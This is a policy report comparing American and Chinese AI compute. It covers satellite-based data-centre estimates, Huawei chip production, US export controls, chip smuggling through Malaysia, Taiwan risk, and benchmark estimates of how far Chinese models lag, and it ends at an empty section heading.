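Analysts can make these estimates from a data centre's cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which large fans and cooling towers on or beside the building have to remove. Analysts can measure this equipment in satellite images and work out how much heat it can remove, which limits how much electricity the computers inside can use. Dividing that limit by the power needed per chip, including the servers and network around it, gives an estimate of the number of chips, and multiplying that by the speed of each chip gives the compute. For Horinger, Epoch AI combined its cooling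 model with Huawei's disclosures and what it knew about which chips were available.

The pictures also show when a building starts operating. Workers began clearing land in three zones in October 2023. One zone never received enough cooling for AI, so Epoch AI does not count it. In June 2025, some of the fans on Building 1 had coloured smears around them, which meant that the cooling was on. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only a moving blade leaves a coloured fringe. The following March, there was water vapour above Building 1's towers, while a crane still stood over Building 4. By May, Building 4 had turning fans and cars parked in front. Building 5 followed in August and raised the site's computing capacity from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents.

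The estimate is weakest on what the racks contain, because photographs cannot show it. Building 6, due in early 2028, has a reported capacity of 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. Epoch AI multiplies this by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, and gets 76,000 chips. Each counts as about half an H100, so the building adds 37,000 H100-equivalents. That figure will be wrong if the building's share of racks in use differs from the district's average.

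SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre in the world. Horinger has 7 percent of its capacity, according to Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of the compute that all of China had at the end of 2025. Horinger should reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by the first quarter of 2028, or 12 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

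Horinger also gets less compute per megawatt than the first Colossus, an older American site. Colossus ran 200,000 H100s and H200s on about 300 megawatts, including cooling, or about 670 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Horinger gets about 480 per megawatt, even without counting the power for cooling. China can make up for this by supplying more power, but it also has to make more chips for the same compute.

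Comparing a single pair of sites is a poor guide to national totals, because a country could match a giant campus with fifteen medium-sized ones. It is a better guide to the largest model each side could train in one place. But the owner of the biggest campus may not use that advantage, and may instead rent the campus out in pieces or use it mainly to answer customers' questions.

### Official totals and planned sites

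Chinese government figures for national computing power look much larger than any of these estimates, but much of the difference may come from the units. China's target for 2025 was 300 exaflops, which *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives as a figure for 32-bit arithmetic. If it were read as 8-bit operations, the target would equal about 150,000 H100s. An H100 performs only about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so the 32-bit figure equals nearly 4.5 million H100s, about thirty times as many.

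It also mixes different kinds of computer. The programme behind the target, "East Data, West Computing", moves data processing to the west of the country. By Hanso's count, China had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, but only 60 "intelligent computing" centres, which are meant for AI. Ordinary data centres store files and run websites, and their processors would be of little use for training an AI model.

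China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of computing capacity in April 2026 that is supposed to be for AI. This equals about 950,000 H100s if the figure counts 8-bit operations, or about 1.9 million if it counts 16-bit operations. The higher number is close to the 2 million H100-equivalents implied by Epoch AI's estimates. That could be a coincidence, because the ministry's total may include idle machines and certainly includes whatever local governments chose to report as AI capacity.

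Some popular rankings err in the opposite direction, placing the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia above China in AI compute. This cannot be right for machines in operation, since China is second in the dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled. The rankings most likely include planned sites. Gulf governments publicise their projects to attract foreign developers, while China says little about its own. The Federal Reserve charted planned clusters through 2030 separately from existing ones, and left China out of the chart of planned clusters because it had too little information on Chinese plans. Adding the two charts together would therefore count unbuilt campuses in the Gulf but no future growth in China.

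Even public plans are poor evidence. One report suggests Horinger could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI calls that phase unconfirmed and leaves it out of its projection. In August 2026, only one new building was under construction.

### What is left for other countries

Countries other than the United States and China together hold about 18 percent of the world's AI compute, according to the trade-based estimate. In the cluster dataset, the European Union had 50,000 H100-equivalents, a seventeenth of the American total and less than half of the Chinese total. Pilz and colleagues say that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, play a marginal role. None of these countries could plausibly reach advanced AI first with the chips it has now.

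America's lead is likely to grow. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the country's largest technology companies to spend some 670 billion dollars on computing clusters in 2026, out of almost 1 trillion dollars in data-centre spending by companies and governments worldwide. It also calls the American lead fragile, because the electricity grid, permits and local opposition increasingly limit what companies can build at home. Gulf states are offering energy and money to attract the next data centres.

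The 18 percent overstates what these countries control, because American cloud companies own some of the data centres there and foreign customers such as ByteDance use others. Still, the figure is almost twice China's share. If Chinese developers rented half of that compute, they would nearly double the amount available to them, but a count by location would still put China at 10 percent.

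## Chip production, trade records and smuggling estimates

China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but its future share of the world's AI compute depends mostly on how much it adds each year. China can make chips, import them legally, smuggle them or rent them abroad, and the United States has at some point tried to restrict all four.

### Who controls each stage

The main parts of an AI chip are the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies the die with data. Nvidia and Huawei design chips, but Nvidia has no factory and pays a foundry to make its chips. The foundry's lithography machines use light to print the circuits onto silicon wafers. The finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep those machines out of China,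 and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030.

TSMC in Taiwan is the leading foundry, with 70 percent of the world's foundry revenue, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Its Chinese counterpart, SMIC, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times to get finer lines, which is slow and expensive. SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chip.

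HBM consists of stacked memory dies connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. Nvidia buys it from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce it in quantity. China is stronger in packaging, the stage that joins memory to the processor, because foreign chip companies have sent that work to Chinese firms for decades.

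China also controls some of the materials its rivals need. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths used to make semiconductors at about 90 percent.

### Huawei's 1.5 million chips

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. He based this on how much memory Huawei could get, since every chip needs some. The last column of the table converts the chips to H100 equivalents, counting each Ascend 950 as about half an H100 and each older 910C as about 0.79.

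| Chip | Source of its memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, slower than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has between six and seven times the computing power. Huawei's chips therefore provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the extremes of Somala's uncertainty ranges. Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI compute that Chinese companies produce, which puts their total at roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Counting Nvidia's American competitors, including Google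 and AMD, would widen the gap again.

The newer chip has the lower rating because Huawei shrank its two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because too many of SMIC's larger dies would have been defective. Defects occur at random across a wafer, so the chance that a die has none falls exponentially as its area grows. Somala gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip, 70 percent of which work. At the same defect density, 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work (0.7 to the power of 400/137), compared with 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre dies.

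The 910C avoided this problem because many of its logic dies came from TSMC, which should not have been supplying Huawei. Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames a lack of basic due diligence at TSMC. Chinese companies also bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months of 2024, just before American controls on memory took effect. Somala expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei therefore can't go on making the 910C in the same way, although the chip provides almost two-fifths of its compute this year.

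### Memory and the forecasts to 2030

After that, Huawei will depend largely on CXMT. Somala uses industry estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. He forecasts that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output.

That percentage is so low because Nvidia's chips are improving too. Nvidia's lead in compute is its lead in usable memory multiplied by its lead in compute per gigabyte of that memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei gets from Chinese HBM, and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, so its lead in compute is nearly 200 to 1. By 2028 the memory ratio falls to 11, but the ratio of compute per gigabyte rises to 9, so the lead is still about 100 to 1.

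The 1 percent is better read as a low baseline than as a prediction. The same method, counting only Chinese HBM, would give Huawei about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, a seventh of what Epoch AI expects. Most of the difference comes from the slower memory in the 950PR and from foreign stacks. The stockpile of foreign stacks will be gone, but Huawei could keep using slower memory or smuggle more HBM. Its published plans show no sign of continued use of slower memory. Somala considers an implausible case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as its Chinese suppliers make in 2028, at a cost of over 40 billion dollars. Huawei's output would then reach 11 percent of Nvidia's.

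His estimate for 2030 is rougher and uses deliberately generous figures for Chinese memory. Huawei would produce between 12 and 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what he expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. That would still be more than twelve times Huawei's 2028 baseline, so the last two years of the decade matter far more to China's position than the years before them.

### The case for Huawei

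Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, or about 300 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, or about 160 H100-equivalents if they are B200s. A Huawei system due at the end of 2026 links 8,192 chips. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei can't do this across thousands of chips, so messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that may be congested. Congestion matters less for the many models that send each piece of text to only a few of their many small subnetworks, because the messages are tiny.

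Somala thinks Huawei competes best with these systems. They could let China train a larger model in one place than its chips' ratings suggest. But they don't increase the national total, because about 180 of the new systems would use up Huawei's entire production for the year.

Software is a bigger obstacle for now. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But the more Chinese developers have to use Ascend chips, the more faults they will find for Huawei to fix. Nvidia's software improved in much the same way.

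Huawei's long-term plan is to stack two layers of logic, which would double the number of transistors in a given area without finer lithography. It is trying this first on phone chips, where a stacked pair is much more likely to work. If 70 percent of phone dies work, both dies will work in about half of all pairs. For 800-square-millimetre AI dies, of which 12 percent work, the figure is about 1 percent. Huawei's first stacked Ascend AI chip is due in 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

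Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China generates more than twice as much as the United States, where grid connections and permits delay new data centres. All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, excluding cooling, if they ran as efficiently as those at its Horinger campus. Over a year, that is less than 0.2 percent of the electricity China generates.

But spare electricity only helps a country that has chips to run on it. A power shortage would cancel Nvidia's 2026 advantage over Huawei only if more than 95% of that year's Nvidia chips stood idle. Nvidia says that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its predecessor, which would let American companies get far more computing from the same grid connection. Power could later determine which country leads if Chinese chip output grows as fast as the generous 2030 calculation allows and American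 construction stalls.

### What the United States has let China buy

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence to receive such chips anywhere in the world, as Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* explains.

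Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip with arithmetic slow enough to be legal to sell to China. Chinese companies bought almost 18 billion dollars' worth, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as only 220,000 H100-equivalents. They therefore paid about 82,000 dollars per H100-equivalent, over three times the price of around 25,000 dollars for an H100 in two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists. This comparison applies to training. The H20 was better at answering users' questions than its rating suggests, because it had fast memory.

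The rules then changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set up a worldwide system of chip licences. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the framework. In April it had stopped H20 exports to China by requiring a licence, but it relented in July. By then China was less willing to buy, and its government restricted H20 imports.

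On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could receive the much stronger H200. In January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review of license applications. The chips must first go to the United States for laboratory tests and would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff there, according to The Computer & Internet Lawyer (2026). In March, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said the company was starting up H200 production for China, according to a photo caption in Gerut (2026), *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*.

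Much depends on how many licences officials grant and how many purchases Beijing allows. About 880,000 H200s would match Huawei's entire 2026 output. In April, Epoch AI still called the effect on legal shipments uncertain.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI made two separate estimates of chip smuggling, one based on chips leaving the legal supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China.

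The first estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undiscovered cases. The second correction is largely guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 80 percent of smuggling is discovered, with a median of 25 percent. Dividing 282,000 by the two ends of that range gives totals of about 2.8 million and 350,000. After all the corrections, the median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

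The second estimate is based on sales in China, where dealers can legally sell these chips and advertise them. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, but a dealer might sell a few hundred chips a year or many thousands. The median for this estimate is 700,000.

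Combining the two estimates gives Epoch AI's median of 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The agreement between the methods is somewhat reassuring, but they aren't fully independent, because some investigations supplied figures for both and both probably count some of the same chips. The trend is clearer than the total. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 160,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000, as Blackwell chips became available and the H20 ban pushed buyers onto the black market.

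### The Malaysian records

Trade statistics provide a way to check smuggling estimates without relying on prosecutors or dealers, because two governments record every legal shipment. Juniewicz compared the two sets of records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China.

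Smuggling would produce this pattern. An exporter in Malaysia has to hide the chips from customs, while the importer in China has broken no Chinese law and can declare them. In October 2026 Malaysian officials intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

Differences in record-keeping could explain part of the gap without any smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent, so a Malaysian server that passes through Singapore can appear in one country's records but not the other's. If the whole 3.2 billion dollars was spent on smuggled chips, it would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the original prices in the Supermicro case, or about 90,000 if black-market prices were twice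 as high. Malaysia would account for between a seventh and a quarter of the median estimate, so either most smuggled chips took other routes or the median is too high.

The allegations against Megaspeed also centre on Malaysia. According to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit networks, the company imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are suspected of having gone to China. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them did.

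In November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local affiliate, SpeedMatrix, had re-exported any chips. The ministry said it had never cleared either company (AsiaOne, *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix*, 2026). Megaspeed has announced an audit of its stock, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

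That same month, researchers reported signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models (Outlook India, *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026). This is weaker evidence of smuggling than it sounds, because a developer can train a model on Blackwell chips located outside China.

### Rented machines and the rule of November 2026

According to Fortune (2025), The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the results home. Most customers don't need to travel, since they can rent chips over the internet. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are the largest known example.

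The American rules had focused on who received the chips, which left renting them mostly legal. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, is meant to close this gap. Exporters of advanced AI chips now need a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already supply such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

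Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia total more than 100 times the threshold. A cluster just below the threshold, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, would take nearly four months to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion word fragments, and today's leading models take much more compute to train.

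A Chinese developer could still rent from many small data centres. The rule adds together sites that are networked to work as one, but unconnected sites would each have their own allowance. The developer could use unconnected sites to answer customers' questions, though not to train one large model.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a user sees, may be harder to police. ByteDance runs one of the largest such systems in the world. A company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, and the data centre's owner may have no way of telling which it is doing.

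The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company owns the recipient. It formally abolishes the Biden framework but brings back part of its approach for five countries. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures before the rule took effect. How much compute China loses will depend on the licences, which officials will again consider case by case.

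### Have the controls worked?

If smuggling continued at its 2025 rate, China would add about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 from smuggling and its own factories, or 7 percent of what Nvidia alone produces. Legal H200s and rented machines would raise the total, but nobody has established by how much.

Some of that gap would exist without any controls, since TSMC and Nvidia were well ahead in 2022. The H20 purchases roughly indicate how much the controls added. At 25,000 dollars each, the same 18 billion dollars would have bought 720,000 H100s. Chinese companies therefore lost around two-thirds of the compute they could have bought with that money, so DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng had good reason to complain about the bans. The ban on advanced lithography machines probably reduced their compute more, because it affects every chip SMIC makes.

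Critics reply that the controls are creating the Chinese competitors they were meant to hold back. Huang called them a failure in 2025, arguing that they had caused American companies to lose the Chinese market and spurred on their Chinese rivals. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about Chinese suppliers. Some evidence supports this view. CXMT has a guaranteed customer for every stack of HBM it can make. Besi, a leading maker of machines for bonding stacked dies, saw China's share of its sales rise from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter.

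However, Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, which assumes that China would have stayed dependent on American chips if the United States had kept selling them. The Chinese government's behaviour suggests otherwise. It was supporting domestic processors long before 2022, and when the United States allowed sales of the H20 in 2025, China restricted imports of it. China seems to want its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips. The export controls have made building that industry more urgent and more profitable, but they have also denied it the best tools.

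Both effects are real, but China is short of compute now, while the benefits of self-sufficiency come mostly after 2028, when its memory production is due to expand. The controls therefore look wise if advanced AI arrives within a few years, but much more doubtful if it arrives in the late 2030s. Their frequent reversals are harder to defend in either case. China had years of warning in which to stockpile parts and build up suppliers, and American officials then allowed sales that eased the shortage. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes something between a bargain with China and strict enforcement as more likely than either.

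### Taiwan

Taiwan makes 62 percent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and China claims the island as its territory. A war or blockade there could stop production of almost all the chips that the American lead in computing power depends on. Factories elsewhere, including TSMC's in Arizona, could not replace the lost output for years.

Daniel Carey of Epoch AI used tables of what each industry buys from the others to trace chips through the Chinese and American economies. He found that China, whose factories put chips into a large share of the world's electronics, is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a shock in semiconductor supply. For AI chips alone, the United States may be more exposed, because Nvidia's chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, while Huawei's newest chips come mainly from SMIC in mainland China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that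 a war would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry but disrupt mainland production far less, because mainland production is hard to stop without bombing the factories.

Losing Taiwan would not immediately end the US lead, since the chips already in American data centres would keep working. The United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China would need about eleven years to make as many at its 2026 rate of production, but Huawei could make that many in a single year under the generous calculation for 2030. The later a crisis over Taiwan came, the faster China could catch up, provided its factories could still get the foreign tools and materials they use.

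## Tests of models: how far apart the two countries are

Chinese companies have about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet their best models trail the best American ones by less than a year. The estimated gap depends on who does the testing. In spring 2026, estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone ranged from about two months to about eight.

### From scores to months

Testers measure how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones by giving many models the same tasks and combining each model's results into a single score. The lag is the time since an American model first scored as high as the Chinese one.

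Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, is a recent example of how the measured lag depends on the dates used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which keeps one scale over several years. Kimi scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. By 3 December no other open-weight model had done better, so the lag had grown to 93 days, and the leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot had unveiled Kimi on 23 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 52 days.

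Raschka compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, not China with the United States. The two comparisons usually give similar results, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are not, but there are exceptions in both countries. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, although Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November without releasing its weights, and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). A comparison of open-weight models therefore leaves Qwen4-Max out.

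### Seven months, then four

The most widely quoted figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag ranged from four to 14 months and was longest just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

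In a newer calculation, Epoch AI found that open-weight models have been an average of four months and eight points behind closed ones since January 2026. The distance in points had hardly changed, although the lag in months suggests rapid catching up. In December 2025 the best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0 and the best Chinese one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points.

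The gap in months can shrink while the gap in points stays the same, because American scores rise in jumps. Epoch AI counts the months from the last day on which the leading American model was no more than a point better than the Chinese one. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and no American model beat it by more than a point until Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. A Chinese model that matched GPT-5's score of 150 on 18 February 2026 would have been three months behind by this rule, but more than six months behind counting from GPT-5's release, as Raschka would.

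By September the gap in points seems to have narrowed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at five. Mozilla also used data from METR, a research group that rates models by the length of task they can finish half the time, measured by the hours it would take a person. By that measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, which could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

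Predictions of this kind deserve suspicion. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open model at the frontier would arrive on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

The difference between the top American and Chinese models was 2.7 percent in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Such percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the scale starts. For example, on Epoch AI's index the best Chinese model of December 2025 was 6 percent below the American leader and about eight months behind. On the Progress Index a year later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leader but three months behind.

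### The American government's tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests itself instead of collecting published scores. It treats models like students and tasks like exam questions, giving each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

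CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so if DeepSeek's model has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its report, the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

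In July CAISI examined GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had released in June. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models had been six to ten months behind through most of 2025.

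*How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb's chart based on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, shows both models much closer to the frontier.

| Chinese model | Test | American model it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
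| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |

CAISI is an American agency with an obvious interest in the result, but it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the scores, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own figure on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. A tester who doesn't know the right settings can make a foreign model look worse than it is. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores, for example, fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommended.

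### Familiar tests and unfamiliar ones

Most of the disagreement about the gap comes from the choice of tasks. On advanced high-school mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored between 96 and 97 percent, about the same as GPT-5.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, it scored 74 percent to GPT-5.5's 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has never published, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. On a mostly secret set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79.

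Developers can tune a model to a public test without cheating. They know what kind of question to expect, collect similar ones for training, and choose the version that scores best. Sometimes the test questions get into the training text. American developers do all this too, so tuning distorts the measured lag only if Chinese developers do more of it or depend more on the scores. They apparently do, since *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

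Long tasks also widen the gap, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Impressions of the gap can differ widely, as they did for Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. When K3 appeared in July 2026, *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of designing web pages. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counted wins for K3 over GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and over Fable 5 on 12.

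In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished six and seven times. On a separate set of 41 weaknesses in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

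These results were preliminary and covered only hacking, which is a poor proxy for general ability. The testers had also switched off safeguards that restrict the American models in public use. Still, the gap in scores was much larger than one would expect from a chart that put Kimi K3 three months behind.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has since closed some of the distance. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with better defences. That is a lag of four or five months, so AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi may have been held back in these tests, since China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

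The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argued in November that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. It cited a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier, so the example is weak evidence that the gap is much shorter than six months. The committee's point about safety is stronger, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards.

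### Models that outsiders cannot test

Every figure so far compares released models. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu, warned at a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that this makes China look closer to the United States than it is. He said the gap "may in fact be widening" because the United States has many models it has not released, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If an American company holds a model back for four months and its Chinese rival releases as soon as it can, a true lag of eight months will look like four.

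China also has unreleased models and might hide more of them in future. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. For now, a secret Chinese lead is less plausible than a secret American one, because a company needs spare compute to train a strong model that it doesn't sell. Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same conference that serving customers already used most of Chinese developers' compute.

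Test scores also don't measure everything that makes a model useful. The American researcher Nathan Lambert thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, according to the summary of his view in 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Yet he was surprised that closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their developers have. He expects closed laboratories to pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users, according to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). Developers of open models get little of that feedback when customers run the models on their own machines.

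### DeepSeek and efficiency

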